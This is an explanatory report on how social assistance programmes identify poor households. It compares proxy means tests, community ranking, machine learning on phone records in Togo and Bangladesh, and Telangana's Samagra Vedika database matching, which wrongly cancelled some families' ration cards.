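Registration was easier to fix than the ranking, though. Bah and colleagues estimate that surveying everyone in the six districts would cost about 11% of the extra benefits that the poorest 30% would receive each year. When they tried to improve the ranking by barring families with savings above about $40, the share of poor households missing the health waiver fell by only 2% to 5%.

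The results also show that a more accurate method can leave out more eligible people if it has fewer places to give. The registry ranked households more accurately than the local selection it replaced. But under the new lists, the share of sampled households with the health waiver would fall from 44% to 33%, and the share of the poorest 30% without it would rise from 45% to 53%. With the same reduced number of places, the old method would have missed 59% of the poorest 30%.

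### Wrong answers and misleading ones

A formula can also work from bad data. In Indonesia's 2011 survey, interviewers filled in 14.7% of entries incorrectly on average, and more than 37% in one area, according to a check that Kidd and colleagues cite. Some errors are deliberate. In Cambodia, independent interviewers revisited households that local interviewers had scored and found that the local interviewers had made over 90% of them look poorer than they were, possibly to bring more money into their villages. If a programme has a fixed number of places, this takes places away from villages where the interviewers were strict.

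A proxy means test can wrongly reject a household even when its answers are accurate. In Zambia, Kidd and colleagues met a couple in their eighties who were caring for a disabled son of about 60. They had almost no income, but the test had rejected them, probably because their house had brick walls, a concrete floor and a tiled roof. They had built it when they were still working.

### Scores that go out of date

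A correct score becomes wrong when a family's circumstances change. Kidd and colleagues used a Ugandan survey that interviewed the same households in 2011 and 2013. Of the households that a test would have correctly selected in 2011, it would have correctly selected only 55% in 2013. About 38% were no longer among the poorest fifth and 21% scored above the cut-off, with some overlap. If a programme had not repeated its survey, all the households selected in 2011 would have kept their places, and newly poor families would have had to wait.

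Many programmes wait much longer than two years between registry updates. Pakistan built its registry from a door-to-door survey in 2010 and 2011, and its next update ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Grosh and colleagues. Only 22% of recipients of the country's Benazir Income Support Programme were poor in all three survey years (2011, 2013 and 2014), and 20% were not poor in any of them. Some parts of Mexico went more than ten years without a new registration.

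It is harder to say how much exclusion outdated data causes. *Poxy Means Testing* (2017), a blog post from Development Pathways, the consultancy where Kidd and his co-authors worked, cites the African simulations. In these, using data one to two years old raised the average exclusion error from 81% to 90%. Those figures are based on a fixed poverty line, so a programme that fills a set number of places would probably lose less accuracy.

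The usual remedy is to let people apply or update their details at any time. Grosh and colleagues recommend this even for programmes that register people through mass surveys, because otherwise new households, recent arrivals and the newly poor have no way to join. In their informal survey, just over half of countries had registries that allowed this, though most African registries were still static. *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025), a World Bank survey of 131 countries, reports a continuing shift away from static registries.

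Open registration helps a couple who have just set up home more than a family whose main earner has lost a job. That family can ask for a new interview, but its roof, floor and schooling haven't changed, so it may well get the same score. Kidd and colleagues argue that the family would have to sell its possessions before the formula classified it as poor, and selling them would also make it harder to recover.

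### Errors in the surveys

All these error rates are calculated as if surveys recorded consumption accurately. Averaging repeat surveys barely reduced exclusion error in the African data, but averaging removes only survey mistakes that tend to cancel out.

Gazeaud (2020), in *Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?*, studied systematic errors in reported consumption. These errors tend to be negatively correlated with true consumption, so surveys tend to understate the gap between poor and rich. He used an experiment in Tanzania that had randomly assigned eight versions of a consumption questionnaire to more than 4,000 households, and compared formulas fitted to data from the most reliable version with formulas fitted to data from the others. The less reliable data reduced the formulas' predictive performance by 5% to 27%.

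This does little to help the tests' defenders. In *A very poor means test?*, his summary of the work, Gazeaud concludes that such mistakes usually make the tests look more accurate than they are under a fixed poverty line. His experiment does not rule out that random mistakes in national surveys inflate some of the errors measured in running programmes, but it suggests that better consumption data would not eliminate the problem.

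### Letting villagers choose

Neighbours may know about an illness or a lost job that a list of possessions would not reveal, but they may also favour their friends. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested both possibilities with the Indonesian government in 640 villages. The World Bank had estimated that the government's main cash transfer missed 47% of the poor in 2005–2006. More than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in that programme because of disputes over who was on the list.

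The experiment took place in one neighbourhood per village, with an average of 54 households. Each neighbourhood had a set number of one-off payments of 30,000 rupiah, about $3. In a randomly chosen third of the villages, a proxy means test determined who received the payments. In another third, residents met and ranked the households from richest to poorest. The remaining villages used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households and the government then applied the test to a shortlist.

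Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices. Community ranking and the hybrid each had an error rate three percentage points higher than the test's. This was a 10% increase, so the test's rate must have been about 30%. That rate counts wrongly excluded and wrongly included households as a share of all households, so it looks much lower than an exclusion error. Kidd and colleagues report that the test in this pilot missed 51% of the poorest 30%. The two figures are consistent, because a programme that selects 30% of households and misses 51% of the poorest 30% misclassifies about 31% of all households.

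The villagers did only slightly worse than the formula overall, and at least as well at finding the very poorest. Simulations of a typical transfer programme showed no significant difference in the effect on poverty. Community ranking was also cheaper. It cost $110 per village, including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the test and $213 for the hybrid.

Residents much preferred ranking households themselves. Villages that did so made 60% fewer complaints than those that used the proxy means test, suggested fewer changes to the list, and had less trouble handing out the money.

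Favouritism did not explain the villagers' extra errors. Alatas and colleagues randomly restricted half of the meetings to local leaders, and these did no worse than meetings open to everyone. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive the money under community ranking than under the test. But only $3 was at stake, so leaders had little reason to cheat, and a monthly payment might have tempted them more.

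Fatigue contributed to the villagers' errors. They were more accurate than the formula on the households they discussed first, but became less accurate as the meeting went on. They also had a different idea of poverty. They judged a widow's household to be poorer than others with the same consumption, apparently because they gave more weight to earning capacity. Their rankings matched households' views of their own welfare better than the formula's did, so some of what the researchers counted as error was disagreement about who is poor.

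Community selection has a mixed record in national programmes. Kidd and Athias found that Vietnam's list of poor households left out 49% of its intended recipients, one of the better results in their review. But the two parts of Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme left out 80% and 87% of theirs.

Tanzania's national programme combines the methods by selecting areas, asking communities to put forward households, and then applying a proxy means test. Sohnesen and Zambro Taibo (2025), in *Who is poor?*, find that each step helps to identify households with low consumption. However, the test may not have added much to the communities' choices. According to earlier World Bank figures cited by Kidd and Athias, it rejected only 3% of the households that communities put forward, although many of those households consumed as much as families the communities had passed over.

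## Do machine learning and phone data find the poor more accurately?

When machine learning models and ordinary regression use the same survey answers, they usually rank households about equally well. Phone records identify fewer of the poor than a household survey would, but an agency can use them to score a whole country without visiting anybody. That makes them most useful in an emergency, or when a programme can spend very little on checking each household.

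### The same answers in a more flexible model

Ordinary regression gives each trait a single weight, so owning a motorbike raises a household's score by the same amount in a fishing village as in the capital, unless an analyst adds a term to allow for the difference. A decision tree sorts households through a series of questions, so the effect of a motorbike can depend on earlier answers. A random forest averages many trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. These models are usually still trained to predict consumption per person, so even a perfect model would predict consumption rather than the eligibility condition written in the law.

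The most encouraging result concerns two countries studied in *Algorithmic targeting of social policies* (Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020). A follow-up paper, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues, 2021), reports that machine learning could extend coverage to nearly a million more poor people there without extra spending. The follow-up also found gradient boosting substantially more accurate than linear regression and other models simple enough for a person to read.

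Elsewhere the gains have been small. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, fitted several proxy means tests to the same 45 household traits in Bangladesh and checked them on households not used in the fitting. When each test selected the 21% of households it ranked poorest, ordinary regression missed 49% of the households it should have selected and a random forest missed 52%. Lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weights on uninformative traits, did best, missing 48%. Results varied by about three percentage points between random splits of the data, so these differences are little evidence that any one method is better.

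Yamin found a larger benefit from machine learning in his simulations for nine African countries. When the payment rule treated predictions as exact, gradient boosting closed 20.7% of the gap between no programme and a perfectly informed one, compared with 14.6% for ordinary regression. He got a larger gain by keeping ordinary regression and allowing for its uncertainty when setting the payments.

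In Indonesia, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray tried to improve the models by grouping neighbouring districts into clusters and fitting a separate model in each. The lowest exclusion error for the poorest 40% fell from 28% to 20%, but the two figures come from models that select different numbers of people. The 28% is for a linear regression with an inclusion error of 28%, which implies that it selected 40% of households. The 20% is for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model, with an inclusion error of 44%, so it must have selected about 57%. If consumption and scores followed the normal distribution in the earlier worked example, the linear regression would miss only about 13% of the poor when selecting 57% of households. Fitting the linear regression separately in each cluster left its exclusion error at 28%.

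A better algorithm cannot make up for answers that contain too little information. Researchers writing on the World Bank's data blog found that every type of model fails in much the same way after an economic shock, because housing, schooling and possessions barely change when a family's consumption drops.

### Phone records and satellite images

Phone records might pick up such a drop sooner, since people can cut their phone spending the week they run short of money. But a phone-based system still needs a survey. Interviewers measure the consumption or wealth of a sample of people, and researchers match the answers to phone operators' logs. The logs record when people called and for how long, whom they contacted, how often they bought credit and which masts their phones used, but not what anyone said. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues turned the logs into 1,578 statistics for each number.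 They then used gradient boosting to find the patterns that best predicted consumption, which included top-ups, mobile data use, the number of different contacts and movement between masts.

Satellite models work similarly but estimate the wealth of places. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) describes how they estimate wealth by neighbourhood where surveys are scarce, and argues that such maps need explicit measures of uncertainty. Even a perfect map would give a poor family the same estimate as its richer neighbours. In the Bangladesh study, choosing the poorest unions (small groups of villages) from a map based partly on night-time lights found 24% of the poorest households, while a lottery would have found 21%.

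### Togo's emergency programme

Togo launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, after a lockdown stopped many people from working. The government had no social registry, and its 2011 census did not record household wealth. It first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified by the occupations listed in a voter register. Later that year it expanded the programme to the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas, but had only enough money to pay 29% of the people there.

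Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, used satellite estimates to rank the cantons and phone records to rank the people in them. The phone scores missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Choosing the poorest prefectures, which are larger districts, would have missed 61%, and a lottery would have missed about 70%.

These rates may understate the error because the researchers could not measure consumption during the pandemic. They instead trained and checked the phone model against a proxy means test that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. In a separate simulation of a national programme, which used survey data on consumption from 2018–2019, phone scores missed 50% of the poorest 29%, compared with 37% for a proxy means test and 48% for giving priority to agricultural workers.

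People without phones could not register or receive the money. In the 2018–2019 survey, only 50% of people in rural areas owned a phone (33% of women and 71% of men). Ownership had probably risen by the time of the programme, and people could register on a shared phone if they had their own SIM card. Even so, 27% of registrations did not match any phone record, probably because the SIM was new or rarely used.

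The national simulation left out anyone whose phone records the researchers could not match. It covered 4,171 of the 6,171 households in the survey, so its 50% exclusion error does not account for the other third.

Many people dropped out before the model could select them. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of them eventually succeeded, after an average of four tries. The model then found 47% of the poorest. If these steps were independent, the programme would have reached about 14% of the people it was meant for. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the sources of exclusion overlap.

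### Three methods in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh study was the first to compare phone scores directly with both a proxy means test and community ranking. It took place in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, where the charity GiveDirectly wanted to pay the poorest 21% of households. Interviewers listed 106,000 households in 201 villages and surveyed the consumption of about 5,000 of them. All four mobile operators in the area supplied records for the people who consented. In 180 neighbourhoods, groups of 12 to 25 residents met to identify the poorest fifth. GiveDirectly then used the phone scores to choose 22,000 households and paid each about $300.

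The table shows exclusion errors from this study and from the national simulation for Togo.

| Method | Bangladesh, poorest 21% | Togo, poorest 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 37% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 58% | 40% |
| Phone records | 68% | 50% |
| Community ranking | 74% | not tested |
| Poorest areas | 76% | 52–55% |
| Lottery | 79% | 71% |

A proxy means test identified 52% of the poorest households in a small area of Bangladesh, compared with 32% for phone records and 26% for community ranking. All the methods would probably have done better across the whole country, because incomes in this area were fairly similar. The proxy means test had favourable conditions, because it used fresh answers to 45 questions and did not have to leave out traits that applicants could easily fake.

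Community ranking did much worse here than in the Indonesian experiment, where it came close to the formula. Aiken and colleagues asked residents to identify households with the lowest "socio-economic status", which may not mean the lowest consumption. Residents were more likely to select widows and widowers than the phone scores or the proxy means test were. But residents' choices also did not closely match households' views of their own wealth, so a different idea of poverty cannot explain most of the gap.

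Residents still preferred the meetings. In a later survey of 1,100 households, they were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. The comparison is rough because the researchers had told residents almost nothing about how the phone scores worked, and the two sets of payments differed greatly in size and timing.

### When the cheaper method does more good

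A less accurate method can do more good if it leaves more money for benefits. To compare the methods, Aiken and colleagues assumed a fixed budget, a fixed number of recipients and equal payments. They valued each payment with a formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much.

Suppose a programme has $5 million, screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. The proxy means test costs $177,900, which leaves $229 for each recipient. Phone scores cost $46,600, nearly all of it for the consumption survey that both methods need, which leaves $236 each. The proxy means test achieves 58.5% of the benefit that free, perfect information would bring, compared with 45.1% for phone scores, 38.8% for community ranking and 32.6% for a lottery.

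This programme has $50 for each household it screens, so a $1.25 visit uses little of the budget. In the Bangladesh example, a dollar paid through the proxy means test does about a third more good than a dollar paid through phone scores, so the test loses its advantage once visits take up about a quarter of the money. Visits more typically cost $4, and at that price Aiken and colleagues put the break-even budget at $15 per household, of which the visit would take 27%. The proxy means test does more good above that budget, and phone scores do more good below it.

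In Togo, where phone scores were closer in accuracy to the proxy means test, the break-even budget was $51. Novissi's rural expansion had about $24 per household, and phone scores did slightly better, achieving 68.1% of the possible benefit compared with 65.7% for the proxy means test.

The estimate that phone scores would be best for up to 30% of countries' programmes comes from applying these two thresholds to 95 countries. Aiken and colleagues divided each country's cash assistance budget by its number of households. Ten countries had less than $15 per household, so phone scores would do better there by either study's figures. Another 19 had between $15 and $51, where phone scores would do better only if they worked as well as they did in Togo. These 29 countries are about 30% of the 95.

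That is an upper limit, and the 19 countries in the middle are doubtful. The Togo figures exclude households without matched phone records, while the Bangladesh figures include them and rank them last. The thresholds also assume that a visit costs $4. If it costs $1.25, they fall to $31 and $4. Agencies can also spread the cost of a survey over several years of payments, although the answers become less accurate over time.

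### How fast the scores go out of date

Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, measured this loss for proxy means tests with surveys from four African countries over ten years. With current data, exclusion and inclusion errors averaged 42.4%. They rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update, so after eight years the error would be about 56%. Changes in the households caused about three times as much of the decline in accuracy as changes in the link between traits and poverty, so refitting the formula without new interviews would not fix most of the problem. The researchers recommend updating both the data and the formula every one to three years. In practice, programmes collect new data every five to eight years, according to Aiken (2024), in *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*.

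Community rankings of who is poor may stay accurate for longer than proxy means tests. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that in Burkina Faso a proxy means test was initially 14% more accurate than community ranking, but less accurate after one year. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) attributes this change partly to residents giving more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

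Phone operators can supply new records cheaply, but the model still needs new survey data to link those records to poverty. In Togo, when either the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10% to 14%. That loss was nearly as large as the gain from using phone scores instead of choosing the poorest areas.

*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users in Haiti. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37 when the researchers applied a 2018 model to data from about two years later. The paper describes this as model decay, but a model trained on the later data did even worse, with a correlation of 0.32. Wealth may have become harder to predict from phone use, perhaps because of the pandemic or because people had moved to internet messaging apps, which the call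 records do not capture.

### Which groups the models miss

One group's error rate can be much higher than the average. Noriega-Campero and colleagues found that both the existing tests and their machine learning replacements produced disparities between groups unless the designers explicitly constrained them.

In Togo, Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone scores ranked some groups as richer than they were. They found no systematic disadvantage for women or particular ethnic groups, and choosing recipients by area produced the largest disparities. But this check covered only households with matched phone records. Rural women were less than half as likely as rural men to own a phone, so the programme could exclude women disproportionately even if its model treated subscribers equally.

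In the Bangladesh study, only 4% of households had no phone, and they were slightly better off on average than the rest. The researchers ranked every household without a score last for aid, a rule that would do much more harm in rural Togo.

Several studies found higher errors in rural areas. In Haiti, the rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.37 in urban areas but only 0.04 in rural ones, though the rural sample had just 124 people. Exclusion errors in the Indonesian spatial models were generally higher in rural districts. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found disparities between urban and rural areas in such maps, and showed that these disparities can affect decisions about who gets help.

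Proxy means tests also miss some kinds of poor households more often than others. Among Bangladeshi households with the same consumption and otherwise similar characteristics, the test was less likely to select those headed by older people and more likely to select large ones.

### Changing behaviour to qualify

Applicants can hide possessions from an interviewer, and they could also make fewer calls if they thought this would lower their score. Phone scores may be harder to manipulate because the formula is complicated. Aiken and colleagues point out in the Togo study that a simple rule that pays the people who spend least on their phones would be easier to exploit, and this rule was also less accurate.

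There is little evidence on how much gaming would affect these systems in regular use. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) reported no distortion from proxy means tests in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, which suggests that fears of gaming can be exaggerated. The accuracy figures from Togo and Bangladesh do not account for people changing how they use their phones once they know that it affects their benefits. Novissi was an emergency programme and GiveDirectly made a one-time transfer, whereas a permanent programme would give people time to learn how to game it.

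A secret or complicated formula is also harder to challenge. A family can show that an interviewer recorded the wrong type of roof, but it would struggle to dispute a score built from 1,578 phone statistics. Carrillo and colleagues kept their complex model because it was more accurate, and then had to build a separate tool to explain individual scores.

### How much exclusion better prediction has removed

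Machine learning has reduced exclusion very little where an agency already has a good household survey. In Bangladesh, the best model reduced it by one percentage point compared with ordinary regression. The two-country result from Noriega-Campero and colleagues suggests that some programmes could gain more, perhaps because their existing formulas are poor.

Replacing the survey with phone records increased exclusion by 20 points in Bangladesh and 13 points in the Togo simulation. But phone records help when the alternative is to choose whole areas. They reduced exclusion by 8 points both in Bangladesh, compared with choosing the poorest unions, and in Novissi's rural expansion, compared with choosing the poorest prefectures. The reduction was only 2 to 5 points in the national simulation for Togo.

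Aiken and colleagues also found that a model using both the phone statistics and the household traits from Bangladesh was generally no more accurate than a model using only one of them. An agency with an eight-year-old registry would probably reduce exclusion more by interviewing people again, since the African surveys suggest that that delay alone adds about 14 points to the error.

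## What happened when Indian states matched databases to judge eligibility?

A proxy means test or a phone score estimates how poor a household is. Database matching instead searches records the state already holds for a fact that disqualifies the household, such as a car or a government job. If the software matches a record to the wrong person, an eligible family loses its food, even if the record itself is accurate.

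India's Ministry of Finance argued for matching databases in *Data "Of the People, By the People, For the People"*, a chapter of its 2018–19 economic survey. It described a hypothetical person rich enough to own a car who still draws benefits meant for the poor. Linking the vehicle registry to the ration list would expose this inclusion error. The ministry added that exclusion errors can be corrected "in the same way", but gave no example. Its model was the southern state of Telangana, whose Samagra Vedika system linked about 25 government datasets.

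### How software decides that two records belong to one person

Telangana linked records across databases without a shared, reliable identity number, using names and addresses as the basis for matching. According to HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020), a senior state official offered the system to the central government in October 2018 as a way to manage without Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. The Supreme Court had restricted the use of Aadhaar three weeks earlier.

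Clerks spell names differently. The human rights group Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna", which a rule demanding identical spelling would treat as two people. Entity resolution is software that decides whether records in different databases refer to the same person even when the details differ. It works in stages:

1. The software cleans the records and puts those that might match into groups, a step called blocking. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which would make about 72 quadrillion pairs if the software compared each one with every other.
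2. Within each group, it compares pairs of records and scores how similar they are.
3. It treats a pair as the same person if the score passes a threshold.
4. It gathers the matched pairs into clusters, each of which becomes one person's profile.

A program then applies the welfare rules to the profile. If the cluster contains a car, the household has a car.

The details of Telangana's version are secret, but an invented example shows how the handling of missing data can change the result. Suppose a ration card belongs to Ravi Kumar and a car to Ravi Teja Kumar, who lives nearby. The software rates their names as 80% similar and their addresses as 70% similar. Names count for half of the score, addresses for 30% and dates of birth for 20%, but the vehicle registry has no date of birth. If the software treats the missing date as a disagreement, the score is 0.61. If it ignores the date and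 rescales the other two weights, the score is 0.76. With a threshold of 0.75, the second method wrongly identifies Ravi Kumar as the car's owner. Amnesty International reports that all of Telangana's databases had names and addresses but only some had dates of birth and fathers' names, so this kind of gap could occur there.

The risk also grows with family size, because one member's car or job disqualifies everyone on the card. If the software wrongly attaches a disqualifying record to 0.4% of people, and these errors are independent, a family of five has a 2% chance of losing its card.

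### How a small error rate removes many families

Suppose a state checks a list that includes 1,000,000 eligible households, and its software falsely matches 2% of them. The state removes those 20,000 eligible households. If it also removes 90,000 ineligible ones, 18% of its 110,000 removals are wrong. The state could still truthfully report that it had treated 98% of eligible households correctly.

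With a higher threshold, the software accepts only closer matches, so it links fewer cars to the wrong people but also misses more of the real owners. The second column below shows what would happen if the higher threshold cut false matches to 0.5%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households removed | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Ineligible households removed | 90,000 | 70,000 |
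| Share of removals that are wrong | 18% | 7% |

The higher threshold removes 15,000 fewer eligible households but leaves 20,000 more ineligible ones on the list. An agency that counts the two errors equally would choose the lower threshold, while one that thinks a wrongful removal is at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment would choose the higher.

Amnesty International argues that governments have a financial incentive to choose the lower threshold. The software costs a lot, and the state has to show that it finds enough fraudulent or duplicate claims to justify the price. When the Telangana government presented the system to the World Bank, it put financial benefits first and avoiding false accusations much later. This is evidence only about incentives, because nobody outside the state and its contractor knows which threshold they chose.

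### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed Samagra Vedika. The fullest account of its use in welfare is the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. The system began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. That year Telangana also tested it on food security cards, the local name for ration cards, and by 2018 the state was using it for most of its welfare schemes.

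The system searches as many as 30 databases. To qualify for a card, a family must have an annual income below 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a city (about $1,800 and $2,400). It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle, and no member may have a regular job, public or private, or own a business such as a shop, petrol pump or rice mill. If the software finds a close enough match between a claimant and a record that would disqualify the family, it marks the claimant as ineligible.

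Some of these rules only approximate poverty, since a family that owns a failing shop can be as poor as its neighbours. Refusing that family still follows the state's rules, but refusing a family because a database wrongly links it to a stranger's car violates them.

Officials still formally made the final decision. They first had to check whether the system approved an applicant, and could then follow its result or give reasons and evidence for going against it. This made refusal the easier choice whenever the software had flagged someone. Before 2016, officials had verified eligibility through documents and home visits, and an official who visited the family's home would normally have discovered that there was no car.

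### Bismillah Bee's card

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The family's ration card entitled the couple to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, about a fortieth of the market price. The state cancelled the card in 2016, held her renewal application for four years, and refused it in 2021 because she supposedly had a car. The state's data-matching system, Samagra Vedika, had wrongly matched her husband, who was then ill with mouth cancer, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

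With help from a local charity, ASEEM, Bee obtained the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake. They then told her that the family's income was over the limit, but the investigation found that this was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

The mistaken match explains the 2021 refusal. The investigation gives no reason for the original cancellation in 2016, when the state was just starting to try the system, so the software may or may not have caused that too.

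Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied in 2018 and received the same answer in 2021. Her husband cannot drive because polio left him paralysed in one leg. She told the reporters that the family paid 10 rupees a kilogram for rice instead of three, and bought it from dealers who had siphoned it from the same scheme. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found her eligible, but said she would get a card only "whenever the state government issues new cards". The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families named in a Supreme Court petition and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all three.

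### Which cancellations the system can explain

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and refused 142,086 new applications, without notice. Samagra Vedika, the system often mentioned with these totals, did not exist for the first two years of that period.

A parliamentary committee counted 521,790 Telangana ration cards deleted between 2016 and 2018, according to The Hans India's *Five lakh bogus ration cards removed in Telangana*. If that count and the total of about 1.86 million for 2014 to 2019 are both right, about 1.34 million cancellations, or 72%, took place in 2014, 2015 or 2019. Some of the early cancellations resulted from other methods. The Siasat Daily's *4 lakhs fake Food Security cards cancelled by T govt* describes almost 400,000 cancellations in a check that began in September 2014. The National Informatics Centre, a central government agency,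 had used its own software to find cards linked to Aadhaar numbers from neighbouring Andhra Pradesh.

Samagra Vedika could therefore have caused at most about 520,000 cancellations from 2016 to 2018, plus an unknown number from 2019. The real number is probably lower. The system was only a pilot in 2016, and states also delete cards when a family moves or its members die, as the food ministry explained in a written answer to the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (2019).

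Database matching does seem to have caused some of the later cancellations. A Hyderabad official told The Siasat Daily that people there had lost their cards because the state found that they had four-wheelers or paid a lot of property tax. Her office was preparing to recheck about 163,000 cards it had rejected between 2016 and 2022.

### The Supreme Court's order and the 7.5%

SQ Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court and appealed after the High Court dismissed his case. At the hearing on 27 April 2022, his lawyer argued that the state had relied on a computer algorithm and given nobody a chance to respond, and the judges noted that it had used 17 parameters, as The News Minute reported. The bench said this was "not a luxury litigation", since the people concerned depended on rations (Chowdhury, 2022, *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*).

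The Supreme Court of India's order in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022) required the state to check in the field every card it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. The state also had to consider requests from cardholders without undue delay and explain on oath what field checks, if any, it had made before the cancellations. The order does not mention the Samagra Vedika software, so the checks it required covered the whole campaign of cancellations, in which the software played some part.

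The state received 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022, the date of the latest published figures when the Pulitzer Center's investigation appeared, it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471. These figures show that the state reversed itself in 7.5% of the cases it had finished reviewing, which is a narrower finding than the investigation's conclusion that the state had wrongfully rejected "at least 7.5 percent of the cards".

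That approval rate may be higher or lower than the true share of wrongful cancellations. Nobody applied for re-verification of about three-quarters of the 1.9 million cancelled cards. Families who knew they were eligible had the most reason to apply, which would push the approval rate up. But some eligible families may have given up or never heard of the review, and an official who trusted the same faulty record could refuse an eligible family that did apply, as happened to Bismillah Bee. The review also took place up to six years after the cancellations, and a family's income could have risen or fallen enough between 2016 and 2022 to change whether it was eligible.

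The possible totals are far apart:

| Assumption | Cards wrongly cancelled |
|---|---|
| Only those approved by July 2022 | 15,471 |
| Remaining applications succeed at the same rate | about 37,000 |
| The same rate applies to all 1.9 million cards | about 143,000 |

One district's figures suggest a rate at the low end of the range. According to a fact-check by Parasa (2024), the state cancelled 95,040 cards in Medchal in 2016, and about 983 were restored after later checks, apparently in the same district. That is about 1% of the cancelled cards, but it cannot be compared directly with the 7.5% because we don't know how many of the cancelled cards officials re-examined.

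Even the lowest total is large, since several people usually rely on each card for food. But officials approved only 7.5% of the applications they processed, even though these came from people who had asked for a review. Unless the review was very poor, most of the cancellations it examined were correct under the state's rules.

### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the head of Telangana's information technology department, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the old system of personal verification had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. Another official, G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, told HuffPost India that owners of cars, businesses and large plots of land were claiming subsidised food while eligible people went without. These are serious arguments, because a family that an official turned away for refusing a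 bribe was also wrongly excluded, and no court ordered a recount of those cases.

The state's accuracy figures do less for its case, because they measure different things and mostly not the thing in dispute:

| Claim | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| "About 96% accuracy" (2019) | How well the system assembles one person's records |
| Errors in under 5% of cases | How often it gives a car or house to the wrong person |
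| 95% efficiency, up from 84% (2024) | How many spurious applications it filters out |

The state's 5% and the review's 7.5% may have different denominators, although the investigation cites the 7.5% as proof that the true error is higher than the state claimed. If the state meant 5% of all households checked, far more than 7.5% of removals would be wrong. In the earlier example, a 5% false-match rate would remove 50,000 eligible households along with the 90,000 ineligible ones, so 36% of removals would be wrong. If the state meant 5% of the matches that led to a refusal, its claim is close to what the review found. The state also said it had corrected most of these errors.

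The claim of 95% efficiency comes from South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), where Ranjan presents the rise from 84% as progress. That figure alone doesn't show how eligible families fared, because lowering the match threshold would also filter out more spurious applications while producing more false matches. Ranjan added that officials check personally when the system overlooks a genuine applicant, and that the investigation had found only "a single case" of wrongful exclusion. By then his government had approved 15,471 cards on review, and the High Court had found two women eligible.

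Independent tests could settle much of this, but the state has not allowed any. It told the reporters that Posidex had "rights over" the source code. When one of them used her right to inspect government files, an official showed her a slide show at high speed and would not let her record or copy it, as she recounts in The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Amnesty International planned to feed invented records into EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and count the mistakes. It gave up after a year of work, mainly because access to the software cost too much. Shrivastava (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)*, explains that the investigative team eventually had to piece together its totals from papers filed in court and the state assembly.

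### The system since 2024

The party that took power in Telangana in December 2023 kept the Samagra Vedika software. The new government asked two government bodies to vet more than 12.5 million welfare applications with software tools, according to Etemaad Daily's *Telangana govt to use tech to identify 6G beneficiaries*, which identifies Samagra Vedika as the information technology department's system. ASEEM later urged the chief minister to scrap Samagra Vedika. The civil supplies minister responded to public concern by promising that the state would not exclude any eligible person or cancel any existing ration card, according to The Hans India's *Confusion reigns supreme among ration card seekers*.

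Telangana's government brought back home visits for new applicants, sending teams to look for vehicles and check electricity bills (*Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*, The Siasat Daily). In July 2025 the state began handing out more than 561,000 new cards (*No bribes, no brokers*, South First, 2025). Until then, people like Maher Bee, whom a court had already found eligible, could not get one. In 2015 the central government had told the Lok Sabha, in a written answer titled *Food Subsidy*, that deleting fake cards makes room for deserving families rather than saving money, but some of those families in Telangana waited years for a card.

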